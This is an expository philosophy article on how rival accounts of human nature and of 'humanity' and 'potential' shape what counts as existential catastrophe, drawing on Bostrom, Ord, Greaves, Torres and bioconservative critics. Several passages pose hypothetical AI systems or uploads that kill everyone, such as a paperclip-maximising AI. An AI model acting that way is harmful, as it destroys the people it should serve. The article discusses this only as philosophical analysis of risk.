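# What Counts as Existential Catastrophe under Rival Accounts of Human Nature

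## What existential catastrophe and human nature mean

An existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of humanity or the permanent, drastic loss of its potential, meaning the value its future could still hold. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe; the usual examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and uncontrolled artificial intelligence. "Humanity" may mean a biological species or something wider, and any judgment of its potential requires a view of what makes a future good. Accounts of human nature differ on both points, so they differ on which futures are catastrophes.

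In one possible future, editing the genes of embryos becomes safe and cheap, and every family does it. Parents choose resistance to disease, then longer lives, better memories and senses that nobody has today. No government forces them, and nobody dies of it. After a few centuries, the changes have added up so much that people could not have children with anyone from the twenty-first century, and no *Homo sapiens* remain. The descendants flourish. They live long, healthy lives with friendships, science and music, and they know where they came from.

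Whether this is a catastrophe depends on what counts as humanity. If humanity is only the species *Homo sapiens* (narrow humanity), it has died out, even if the process was pleasant. If humanity also includes any descendants or successors with certain valued properties, whatever their biology (broad humanity), it has survived and may have come closer to fulfilling its potential.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the broad view, arguing in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that a change of this kind need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable, depending on what people changed into. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, objects that the broad definition hides a conflict. Two people can both say they oppose human extinction while one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other would welcome a "superior" species replacing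 it. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, similarly ask whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but computer emulations of human minds kept running, and they leave the question open.

Even the narrow view is ambiguous, because biologists have competing criteria for where a species begins and ends. Most treat a species as a stretch of a family tree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* explains. The descendants in the example are a new species if membership requires being able to interbreed with people alive today, but they may still be *Homo sapiens* if a new species arises only when a lineage splits in two, because the whole population changed together.

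### Why existential catastrophes rank above other disasters

The best-known argument for the ranking comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill about 7.9 billion, and the 100% war about 80 million more. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. The 100% war would end a history that survivors of the 99% war could resume.

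Bostrom estimates that if a billion people at a time could live on Earth for a billion years, an existential catastrophe could prevent at least 10^16 lives of normal length, without counting any life in space or on computers. Reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least as much, in expectation, as saving a hundred million lives. The calculation assumes, as Bostrom acknowledges, that lives usually have positive value, that their value adds up, and that a life counts the same whether it exists already or is yet to come.

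Parfit observed that two different groups would agree with the ranking. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would point to the happiness that never came about. Others care little for the total and a great deal for science, art and progress towards a just world, and the highest achievements of those kinds probably lie in the future. Neither reason depends on species, and in the example of the altered families the happiness, science and art all continue. Parfit's reasons therefore do not show that this future is a catastrophe, even though Parfit wrote of destroying "mankind". Anyone who still considers it a catastrophe needs a further reason, and a view of human nature is an obvious source.

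Some philosophers reject the ranking itself. Torres distinguishes going extinct, a process that may involve great suffering and early death, from being extinct, the state that follows. If only the process is bad, the last person's death makes a disaster no worse than any other death does, because nobody is left to suffer from humanity's absence.

This disagreement is about whether people who never exist can lose anything that counts. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, examines it through the philosopher Jonathan Glover's case of a pill that makes everyone now alive as well off as possible but also infertile, so they become the last generation. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that taking the pill would make things worse, and that the explanation must refer to the people who could have had good lives and now will not. Roberts agrees that such possible people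 matter for their own sakes, but argues that this does not mean all their losses matter. One can consistently hold that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who bears it exists at some time in that outcome. This fits the common view that people must do well by the children they have but have no duty to have any. McMahan's explanation is incomplete until someone rules that principle out.

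Whether members of the public share Parfit's view that extinction is uniquely bad seems to depend heavily on what future they think would be lost. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, gave British and American participants a version of Parfit's comparison in which the lesser catastrophe kills 80% of people instead of 99%. Among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, only 23% of the British and 19% of the Americans thought the step from 80% to 100% was greater than the step from 0% to 80%. In groups told that the survivors would go on to a very long future, better than today in every way, the shares were 77% and 67%.

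A later set of surveys, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), found that about two thirds of participants in the United States and China thought extinction within a century would be bad. Most had in mind an event that killed everyone and caused a great deal of suffering, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would think about humanity's gradual and painless change into something else.

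### Four senses of human nature

People who appeal to human nature in these debates may mean any of four things.

The strongest is an essence, a property that all humans and only humans have, that makes them human, and that they cannot lose without ceasing to be human. Essentialism is the view that such a property exists. In *A Plea for Human Nature*, Machery (2008) states the idea as a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for being human. Descartes thought that language set humans apart from both animals and machines. Other philosophers have proposed reason, morality, humour or the knowledge of death. Whether the altered families' descendants are human can depend on which essence we choose. If it is language, they are fully human as long as they talk, but if it is some feature of the unedited human genome, they stopped being human when the last family edited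 it out.

Biology gives essentialism little support. People who lack legs, inner organs, or the capacity for language are still human. David Hull argued in *On Human Nature* (1986) that species evolve only because their members vary, so a fixed set of traits common to all humans is very unlikely. If such a set existed at some moment, it would be largely an evolutionary accident, and an ethics built on it would rest on that accident. An organism belongs to the species mainly because it descends from other members.

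An essentialist can reply that the essence was never meant to be biological. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a line of thought through Aquinas and Kant in which what matters about humans is that they are rational beings, or persons. This reply avoids Hull's objection, but it also means that angels, aliens and artificial agents could be persons, while some members of the human species might not be. An essence of that sort gives no reason to care whether *Homo sapiens* in particular survives.

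A more modest use of "human nature" covers the traits typical of the species. Machery defends this use and defines human nature as the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of their evolution. These include walking on two legs, the capacity to speak and the fear of a sudden noise. The belief that water is wet is not part of human nature in this sense, although almost everyone holds it, because people learn it from experience. A typical trait need not be universal. A person with damage to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, may not startle at a noise but is no less human. The trait need not be unique to humans either, since many animals also startle.

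The claim that humans share many traits is therefore much weaker than essentialism, and the evidence against essences does not refute it. Fewer conclusions also follow from it. Machery says that human nature in this sense can change and that there is nothing wrong with lacking one of its traits. The descendants of the altered families have changed human nature in this sense. To conclude from this that humanity has ended, or that something terrible has happened, one has to add either essentialism or a separate claim about value. Ramsey (2023), in *Human Nature*, notes that some philosophers go to the other extreme and conclude that humans have no nature because they have no essence.

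In a third use, human nature is a norm, or standard, for a good human life. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who argued that a good thing of any kind performs its characteristic function well, as a good eye sees well, and that the characteristic function of a human being is to live by reason. The modern philosopher Martha Nussbaum has listed central human capacities, including play, humour, autonomy and practical reason. On this approach, we would judge the descendants by how they live. If they had bred out humour or handed all their decisions to someone else, they would have fallen short of the standard, however long they lived. Unaltered humans who did the same would also have fallen short.

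The difficulty is where the standard comes from. Evolutionary theory does not supply one, because it includes no notion of a fully developed form that members of a species ought to reach. Nussbaum accepts this and says that ethical judgement has to settle which beings count as fully human. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that it is then unclear what the concept of human nature still contributes. A political objection is that a norm for the whole species may override the standards that particular groups, such as deaf communities, set for their own lives.

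The last account holds that humans have no fixed nature and make themselves. Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism is a Humanism*, contrasts a person with a paper-knife. The artisan knows what the knife is for before making it, so its essence precedes its existence. Sartre thinks no God designed human beings, so they exist first and define themselves afterwards. Someone who agrees with him could welcome the future of the altered families or object to it, depending on how much freedom the children had to make something else of their lives. The alteration violated no design for human beings, but the parents chose it for their children, and self-making is something people do for themselves.

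### Three families of accounts

Three broad positions on altering human beings draw on these ideas.

Bioconservatives hold that we have strong moral reason to keep human nature roughly as it is and to refuse technologies that would alter it deeply. They would probably see the future of the altered families as a grave loss, and perhaps as an existential catastrophe, even though nobody was forced and nobody suffered.

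Transhumanists hold that people may, and often should, use technology to improve human nature, even beyond the present human range. Many of them would count the same future as a success, and Bostrom suggests that permanently preventing any such change might itself be an existential catastrophe.

Pluralists hold that there is no single correct account of human nature or the human good, and that many forms of life therefore have a claim to continue. They would ask how varied the descendants' lives are, and whether a family that wanted to stay unchanged could really have done so.

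Bioconservatives disagree among themselves about which features of human nature need protection and why. Transhumanists disagree about what should happen to *Homo sapiens* once there are posthumans, which are beings descended from or made by humans, with capacities far outside the present human range. According to Torres, many transhumanists are largely indifferent to the fate of *Homo sapiens*, and some openly argue that it should die out. Torres writes as an opponent, and Bostrom's claim that leaving the species behind need not be a catastrophe is much milder than the views Torres describes.

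"Pluralist" is the loosest of the three labels, because it groups writers who do not all use the word, and some who do use it mean something narrower. Maria Kronfeldner, Neil Roughley and Georg Toepfer, in *Recent work on human nature* (2014), argue that there are several concepts of human nature, each with a legitimate role in some branch of science. One can accept that and still believe there is one best way for human beings to live.

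## How the standard definitions use the words humanity and potential

Philosophers use the word "humanity" in many ways, and Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, sees no clear agreement on what it means. Anyone who defines existential catastrophe has to choose a meaning for both "humanity" and "potential". The standard definitions, which date from between 2002 and 2023, all take the broad view of humanity, but they draw its boundary in different places and leave much open about what its potential is.

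### From posthumanity to technological maturity

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) called a risk existential if it threatens either the end of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or a severe and lasting loss of that life's potential. He based this definition on sorting risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and existential risks are global and terminal. A terminal outcome need not kill anyone, because "terminal" also covers outcomes in which people survive but lose most of their potential to live "the sort of life they aspire to".

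The paper divides existential disasters into four classes, with names inspired partly by T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men":

- In a bang, Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate.
- In a crunch, human life continues but humankind permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity.
- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises, but it is an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
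- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then changes, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have vanished or survive only to a tiny degree.

Posthumanity here means a society of posthumans, which we might one day become. Whether an outcome counts as a crunch, shriek or whimper depends on whether people reach posthumanity and how well it turns out. If nobody ever fights a nuclear war and people live contentedly for as long as the Earth lasts, but becoming posthuman proves too technically difficult, the outcome is a crunch of the kind Bostrom calls "technological arrest". He acknowledges that, under his definition of existential risk, failing to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster.

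Whether an outcome counts as a shriek also depends on what is desirable. The paper gives the example of the many people alive today who would like to become posthuman themselves. If a desirable posthuman world must include as many of them as possible, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because almost everyone now alive would have died first. A breakthrough in life extension, or widespread freezing of the dead for later revival, could prevent this. Bostrom leaves open whether desirability should be judged this way.

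The main example of a whimper is competition between machine intelligences and uploads, which are minds transferred from brains to computers. Both could copy themselves almost instantly, so selection among them would be fast. Those that spent some of their resources on play or other unproductive hobbies would fall behind and might die out. The winners could be very capable without doing anything we value, and they might not be conscious. Intelligent life from Earth would survive but lose most of its potential.

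In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom changed both the definition and the classes of existential risk. Extinction now has to be "premature" to count, which excludes a civilisation that achieves most of what it could and then dies out when the universe can no longer support it. The potential at stake is now the potential for "desirable" development, a condition that the 2002 paper had attached to particular classes rather than to the general definition.

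The new classes refer to technological maturity instead of posthumanity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its capabilities give it close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. It could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, alter human biology, and build computers that run conscious minds. It does not have to do any of this, as long as it could do so easily and quickly if it decided to. The four classes are:

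- Human extinction: humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. It may collapse without recovering, level off far below maturity, or go through repeated collapses and recoveries.
- Flawed realization: humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that allows only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can feasibly put right.
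- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later developments permanently ruin them.

Some disasters have changed category since 2002. Destruction by a hostile alien civilisation was then classed as a "whimper" and is now a leading candidate for "subsequent ruination". Harmful competition among machine intelligences now falls under "flawed realization", as a case where a good beginning is bound to degenerate.

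Dropping posthumanity from the classes matters most for classifying futures in which people stay as they are. A society might have nearly the best technology possible but a government that permanently forbids anyone to use it on human bodies or minds. Under the 2002 classes, this was a crunch. Under the 2013 classes, the society has arguably reached technological maturity, because maturity depends on having capabilities, not on using them. Its future is then an existential catastrophe only if the ban makes it dismally flawed, as Bostrom suggests it might.

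### Who counts as humanity

Bostrom's 2013 paper defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, and a note defines "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Bostrom chose this group rather than *Homo sapiens* because he saw no reason to suppose that the biological concept of a species corresponds to what we have reason to value.

The test does not mention consciousness, so a civilisation of machines that does brilliant science but feels nothing counts as humanity. Bostrom still treats its success as a catastrophe, since the future would be wealthy and capable but, arguably, nobody would be there to enjoy it. The civilisation fails to fulfil its potential, so the case belongs under flawed realization.

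If *Homo sapiens* died out and another intelligent species evolved on Earth millions of years later, that species would also be intelligent life originating on Earth. Under this wording, humanity would oddly have disappeared and then returned. Bostrom discusses this possibility under human extinction and warns that the new species might lack the qualities we have reason to value. On this view, intelligence may be necessary for a good future but is not sufficient.

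Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, defined existential catastrophe more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020) as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". According to Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Ord does not mention extinction separately because that would be superfluous, since humanity loses its potential if it goes extinct. Ord uses "humanity" as shorthand for much the same thing as Bostrom's phrase, though it sounds narrower, and includes any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. A moral agent can make choices based on what is right and wrong. Bostrom's test omits this ability, which a machine might lack even if it mastered physics.

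Greaves begins with the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species, and finds two faults in it. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, so only early extinction can be the catastrophe. The disappearance of the species also need not matter if whatever replaces it has the properties that made humans special.

She names two such properties. Humans are highly sentient, which gives them a greater capacity for well-being than most other animals. Their intelligence has let them develop technologies that raised population and living standards, and it gives them a realistic prospect of settling beyond the Earth. She therefore defines extinction as the premature end of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". This life does not have to remain on Earth, because location has no moral importance in itself, but an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for its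 loss.

Greaves requires humanity to be sentient, so on her definition the unfeeling machines are not humanity and humanity has died out, whereas on Bostrom's it has survived and wasted its potential. Both would normally call this outcome a catastrophe. But Greaves adds that a takeover by machines without feelings need not be a catastrophe if they go on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. More fundamentally, she cares that such lives exist, and what counts as humanity is a fallible guide to where they are likely to be found.

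Some writing in the field still uses the narrow sense of "humanity". *Human extinction*, a reference entry on the effective altruism site EA Forum, defines human extinction as the destruction of all members of *Homo sapiens*. The entry's next sentence cites Ord's typology of existential catastrophes, although Ord uses "humanity" to cover much more than the species.

### Good extinction and bad extinction

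Two cases in Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, test who should be included.

In the first scenario, millions of years of natural selection turn *Homo sapiens* into a new species that is more intelligent, wiser, fitter and more altruistic than we are. Its members know how to build technologies that could destroy the universe and how to prevent anyone from using them that way. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, yet the outcome seems desirable. Torres calls this the problem of good extinction.

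In the second case, called the problem of bad extinction, engineers upload a conscious human mind to a supercomputer. It thinks far faster than a biological brain and copies itself into a population that soon becomes superintelligent. But the original mind belonged to a religious extremist, and every copy shares the extremist's beliefs. The uploads kill everyone on Earth. They then develop every advanced technology, colonise the cosmos and live happily from then on.

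| Definition | Who counts as humanity | A better species evolves from ours | Uploads kill everyone and thrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow view | *Homo sapiens* | Humanity is extinct | Humanity is extinct |
| Bostrom (2013) | Life from Earth capable of language, science, technology and cumulative culture | Humanity continues | Humanity continues |
| Ord (2020) | Much the same group, including new kinds of moral agents | Humanity continues | Humanity continues, if the uploads are moral agents |
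| Greaves (2023) | Intelligent and sentient life from Earth | Humanity continues | Humanity continues, if the uploads are sentient |

Anyone who shares Torres's intuition that the arrival of the better species is good should conclude that the narrow view gets this case wrong. The broad definitions avoid this problem, as Torres accepts, and Bostrom's 2013 paper explicitly allows for such a change.

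That paper only partly answers the question about the uploads. They come from Earth and can do science, so humanity has not died out, and they reach technological maturity, so it has not stagnated. The remaining possibility is that their future is dismally flawed. Bostrom allows for this, because his examples of flawed futures include one that has vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks some other crucial ingredient.

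In the 2002 paper, Bostrom describes a similar case, in which one uploaded mind becomes far more intelligent than everyone else, stops others from uploading, and shapes the posthuman world to its own preferences. He classes this as a shriek because such a world may realise only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. If freedom of thought is a crucial ingredient of a good future, the extremists' civilisation fails for a similar reason. Torres concedes in a note that the counterexample assumes something like the transhumanist idea of potential, on which growth and technical power count as success.

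This reply does not answer the main objection, because its case against the uploads rests on the civilisation they build afterwards and gives no weight to their having killed everyone. If the original mind had belonged to someone tolerant and curious, and its copies had committed the same murders before building a splendid civilisation, none of the four classes would clearly apply.

Bostrom has other grounds for objecting to the killing, though none of them makes the outcome an existential catastrophe by definition. One argument in the 2013 paper is that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, then killing everyone is presumably wrong too. Bostrom also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the human future as a shared project that includes particular cultural traditions and the lives of our grandchildren. Adams values that project's continuity with the past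 in its own right, and the uploads have broken that continuity. Bostrom's paper also lets an outcome count as an existential risk if we reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, even when we know exactly what will happen and are unsure only about its value. People unsure whether the uploads' future has value could therefore treat it as an existential risk.

As a repair, Torres tentatively suggests defining the victims as our current population or any future population that we care about. Becoming the better species is then not a disaster, because we would be glad to do so, but the uploads destroying our lineage is a disaster, because we do not want that to happen. Both verdicts are the intended ones, but they depend on who "we" are. A committed transhumanist and someone devoted to *Homo sapiens* care about different future populations, so they would still disagree about which events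 are catastrophes.

### Several kinds of extinction

Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, counts at least six kinds of human extinction and defines three. Terminal extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. Final extinction occurs if that happens and we leave no successors. Normative extinction occurs if we have successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. In the Futures Podcast's *Human Extinction w/ Dr. Émile P. Torres & Prof. Steve Fuller*, Torres adds a fourth, premature extinction.

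The evolution of a better species is only a terminal extinction. An AI that kills everyone to turn their atoms into paperclips also causes a terminal extinction, which is not final because the AI succeeds us. It is a normative extinction, though, because the AI does nothing of value. The murderous uploads also cause a terminal extinction that is not final, and whether it is normative depends on what one thinks successors ought to be like.

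Torres argues that transhumanists and like-minded thinkers ultimately care only about final and normative extinction. This is close to true of the broad definitions, because the end of *Homo sapiens* is not by itself an existential catastrophe under any of them. It is less fair to the people who use those definitions, since someone can leave mass murder out of the definition and still think it a terrible wrong.

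*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) uses the same distinctions in an argument about hidden disagreement. It starts from a minimal definition, under which human extinction has happened if members of "humanity" existed at one time and none exist at some later time. If a superintelligent AI killed every human being and continued to exist, it would count as a member of humanity in Bostrom's sense, because it is intelligent and comes from Earth. Human extinction would therefore not have occurred. Torres compares such an event to genocide rather than to the killing of all humanity.

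Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill use a narrower test in a paper on longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a moral priority. Their definition of "human" covers *Homo sapiens* and any descendants, biological or not, with at least comparable moral status. An AI that killed everyone would count as human only if it had that status and was our descendant.

Two people who both oppose human extinction can therefore be working against each other, since one may be trying to create the species that will replace *Homo sapiens*. In the article on health care ethics, Torres concludes that "I oppose human extinction" is meaningless until the speaker explains both what the term means and whether extinction is bad because of the process of dying out or because of the absence that follows. "Meaningless" is too strong, since almost everyone who says it opposes the violent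 death of eight billion people, but the statement does leave open who should inherit the future.

Torres applies the argument to a statement that the Center for AI Safety released in May 2023, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Its signatories included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The statement did not define extinction, so people with conflicting hopes for *Homo sapiens* could all sign it. Torres also claims that its main impetus came from a worldview in which the fate of our species is secondary. Torres cites the Center's funding and the published views of some prominent figures as evidence, but accepts that not every signatory shares that worldview.

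### Three readings of potential

The word "potential" is at least as difficult as "humanity". Torres points out that a transhumanist may measure progress towards it by productivity, economic growth and how close humans are to becoming posthuman, while an anarcho-primitivist may hold that humans will fulfil their potential only by returning to hunting and gathering. Others would rather measure happiness than economic output. Torres thinks no facts could settle the dispute.

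Even people who agree about what is valuable need to know how to measure potential when the future is uncertain. Greaves tests three readings of "potential" on an example in which a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world. Advanced technology makes the dictatorship very likely to last until humanity dies out, and the chance that someone will overthrow it is about 1%. Most people would want to call this takeover an existential catastrophe.

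Perhaps potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. The dictatorship then does almost no damage to humanity's potential, because the best future remains possible as long as the regime might fall. Another objection is that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. One could reply that only realistic possibilities should count, but "realistic" here must mean "sufficiently probable", so the definition has to account for probabilities.

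Another reading identifies potential with expected value, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose that before a dictatorship takes over, the future has an expected value of 100 units, with extinction worth zero. After the takeover, there is a 99% chance that the dictatorship lasts and the future is worth 5 units, and a 1% chance that it falls and the future is worth 100 again. The expected value is now 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or 5.95 units. About 94% of the expected value has gone, although the best possible future is as good as before.

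Greaves complains that this reading makes the word "potential" redundant, though she does not object to its substance. She thinks defining existential catastrophe directly in terms of expected value would be less confusing.

The remaining proposal, which Ord considers, defines potential as the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. This has some appeal, since we often speak of people's potential as what they could achieve if they made the most of their abilities. But a lasting dictatorship is a catastrophe because we do not expect humanity to act as well as it can. If everyone did, the rulers would presumably give up power, so this proposal excludes scenarios that the definition of existential catastrophe is supposed to include.

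Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. The fraction is the loss that the event would cause divided by the loss that immediate and painless extinction would cause. She suggests that 90% might count as "large", though 50% would also be reasonable.

- Helping someone across the road can change which people are later born, and by an unpredictable route this might lead to a totalitarian takeover a century from now. If the definition referred to the value actually lost, the act of kindness would be an existential catastrophe. It is not one if the definition refers to expected value, because nobody could have foreseen the result.
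- A dictatorship may be permanent from the start while only its inner circle knows this. If the public later finds out, its expectations collapse, but the catastrophe happened at the takeover. Greaves therefore does not simply update probabilities on the news. She asks what would follow if the discovery occurred, holding fixed whatever it does not cause, and the discovery does not cause the dictatorship to be permanent.
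- A sadist might create an astronomical number of people this century who live in constant torture and leave no descendants. The loss of value could be as large as that from extinction, even though life returned to normal after 2200. The word "permanent" excludes this unrealistic case and keeps attention on losses that continue through the whole of the future.

The comparison with extinction only works if extinction is enormously bad, as Greaves acknowledges. If someone thinks painless extinction would be no loss at all, then a large fraction of that loss is zero, and under the formula any event that lowered expected value even slightly would be an existential catastrophe. Such a person can still regard a permanent dictatorship as a vast disaster, but needs another standard to measure it.

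Using expected value also leads to a strange result in the tolerant version of the murderous uploads case. Ord and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt use the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. If the uploads' civilisation was expected to be far better than whatever humans would have achieved, the event that killed everyone could meet the definition of a eucatastrophe. Giving weight to how the future comes about, as well as to what it contains, can avoid this result. Greaves allows for this in principle, noting that a large enough loss of some value other than welfare could also be an existential catastrophe.

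### Descriptive and evaluative classes

Bostrom holds that only some of these judgments require a view about value. Human extinction and permanent stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, namely whether intelligent life from Earth survives and whether it reaches a certain level of capability. Flawed realization and subsequent ruination are evaluative, because nobody can tell whether a future is dismally flawed without some idea of what a good one would be.

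The concept as a whole is therefore partly evaluative, and Bostrom compares it with "democracy". We can tell without making a value judgment that a black hole is not a democracy, but we cannot classify some other cases without making one. Almost everyone would call it a catastrophe if a small population lived for ever in misery in a ruined ecosystem while powerful technology went unused, but Bostrom expects more dispute about fundamental transformations of human nature.

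A descriptive criterion can classify a future as an existential catastrophe when many people would disagree. If humanity lived in peaceful, reasonably comfortable farming communities until the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable, it would never reach technological maturity. This would be permanent stagnation and hence an existential catastrophe, however much the farmers enjoyed their lives. The 2013 paper describes existential catastrophes as causing death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. The farmers may live better than most people do today, so the reduction can only be relative to what a more advanced civilisation could have had. Bostrom considers the lost opportunity "prima facie" enormous, meaning enormous unless some further consideration counts against it, because mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives.

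The farmers could accept the classification and deny that anything had gone wrong. Bostrom states that the definition of existential catastrophe does not require it to be bad all things considered, though he thinks most existential catastrophes would be. Every premature extinction counts, even one that would be fairly benign under some theories of value. An existential catastrophe could also be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain.

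In his 2002 paper, Bostrom considered the possibility that everyone might decide to stop reproducing, and the old pessimist claim that it is better not to exist. He wrote that if the claim were true, the resulting extinction should not count as an existential disaster. Under the 2013 definition it would count, and whether to regret it would be a separate question.

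## The bioconservative account of what must be preserved

Under the broad definitions, a change in human nature is an existential catastrophe only if it destroys a large part of the future's value. Bioconservatives argue that some changes would do this no matter how well our descendants lived, because something of great value depends on our staying roughly as we are. They disagree about what that is, and their candidates include the basis of equal rights, the goods of a mortal life, a child's freedom from being designed, and the capacity for responsibility. An objection to the argument for one candidate often does not apply to the others.

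### What gives humans equal worth

In *Transhumanism*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2004) is concerned first with equality. The American Declaration of Independence called all men equal when women and black people did not count. Advanced societies, he writes, realised only slowly that simply being human entitles a person to political and legal equality. He thinks this entitlement depends on the belief that everyone shares a human essence, beside which differences in skin colour, beauty and even intelligence are minor. Transhumanists want to modify that essence. If some people became superior beings, they might claim superior rights, and everyone else would face pressure to modify themselves too.

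Fukuyama calls the human essence Factor X, meaning whatever remains of a person once we set aside everything accidental. According to a review in The Christian Century, it consists of reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions. Fukuyama thinks none of these is enough alone and that what matters is how they combine in a whole human being, so a technology could damage Factor X by altering only one of them. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he supports technology with clearly therapeutic aims but opposes redesigning the species.

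Many religious believers instead explain equal worth by the belief that God made human beings in his own image. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. The Pope signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, a letter on the condition of workers in industrial economies. The date suggests that he sees AI as an upheaval comparable to industrialization.

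In Catholic teaching, a person's worth is independent of their abilities. *Dignitas Infinita*, a 2024 declaration from the Vatican's doctrine office, holds that people have dignity simply because they exist and God created and loves them, and that they keep it in every circumstance. A newborn baby or a person with advanced dementia therefore has the same dignity as anyone else. This view depends on a theological premise that many people reject.

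### What makes a human life good

Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, is more concerned with what makes a life go well than with who has rights. In *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, Kass (2003) finds the distinction between therapy and enhancement too vague to settle much. Growth hormone may seem like therapy for someone with genetic dwarfism and enhancement for someone who is merely short and unhappy about it. But if doctors bring short people up to the average, people of average height become the short ones and can make the same claim to treatment. Kass would rather ask which uses of biotechnology are good.

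Kass's main example is a body that does not age. Wanting one for yourself or someone you love seems reasonable, so he asks what would happen if everyone had one. People would keep the strength of a thirty-year-old until they died suddenly at a great age. No son would become stronger than his father, the old would have no reason to make way for the young, and the young would take longer to mature. Kass expects such a world to become hostile to children. He also thinks that knowing our time is short helps make us serious, open to beauty and capable of virtue.

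Kass's second argument is about the mind. When a friend's arrival cheers us up, we can understand why we feel better. A drug might produce the same mood, but it would act on us without our taking part or understanding what it meant. Kass similarly doubts that someone with a physics textbook downloaded into a brain chip would know any physics. For Kass, happiness accompanies activity that people can recognise as their own, and a world that supplied the feeling without the activity would have lost what mattered.

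The philosopher Nicholas Agar reaches a similar conclusion from a weaker assumption. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he defends species-relativism, the view that members of one species may rightly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. This view requires only that some things are good for humans because of what humans are generally like, not that every human shares an essence.

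Raising a helpless child over many years is one of the best things in many human lives. Posthumans who reproduced by copying themselves fully formed would not have this experience and might not want it. On Agar's view, they need not be making a mistake, but humans still have good reason not to become like them, since humans would be giving up what they value for goods that suit somebody else. Agar objects to radical enhancement, which would take people far beyond present human abilities, but not to more moderate improvements.

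### Being born instead of designed

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas is concerned about parents choosing their children's genes. Suppose two parents want their daughter to be a musician. If they press her to practise, she can argue, refuse, and decide as an adult what to make of her upbringing. If they choose her genes for musical talent before she is born, she has no chance to argue, because their intention is already part of her body. She may share their ambition and be happy. Habermas worries about the daughter who does not share it, and parents cannot know in advance whether theirs will.

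Habermas expects two kinds of harm to a daughter whose parents designed her. She may no longer be able to see herself as the undivided author of her own life. She may also be unable to see herself as her parents' equal, because she can never change places with them. Preventing a severe disease is different, since parents can reasonably assume that their child would have agreed. Habermas also thinks that morality as a whole depends on people recognising one another as free and equal, so if designing children became normal, the damage would extend well beyond individual families.

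*An Empirically Informed Critique of Habermas' Argument from Human Nature* attributes to Habermas, in its abstract, the stronger objection that enhancement alters the essence that makes a child who he is. His argument does not depend on this claim. His main example is a partial genetic change that leaves the child's identity intact, and he is troubled that somebody else chose it.

The American philosopher Michael Sandel also objects to designing children, but for another reason. In *What's Wrong with Enhancement*, Sandel (2002) points out that children do not choose their own sex, height or eye colour anyway, so parents who design them do not take that choice away. He thinks the fault lies in the parents' desire for mastery and their failure to appreciate that life is a gift and that not everything in the world is open to whatever use we like. He applies the same thought to animals. If engineers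 removed a hen's desire to roam, she might suffer less in a small cage, and no human would lose any freedom. Anyone who still finds this troubling needs an explanation that does not depend on human autonomy.

In *The Case against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) describes what people would lose if they stopped regarding talents as gifts. Parents learn humility from loving children whose traits they could not choose. If they could choose, they would become responsible for every trait they selected or failed to select. Successful people would more easily believe they had earned everything they had, and they would feel less solidarity with the unlucky.

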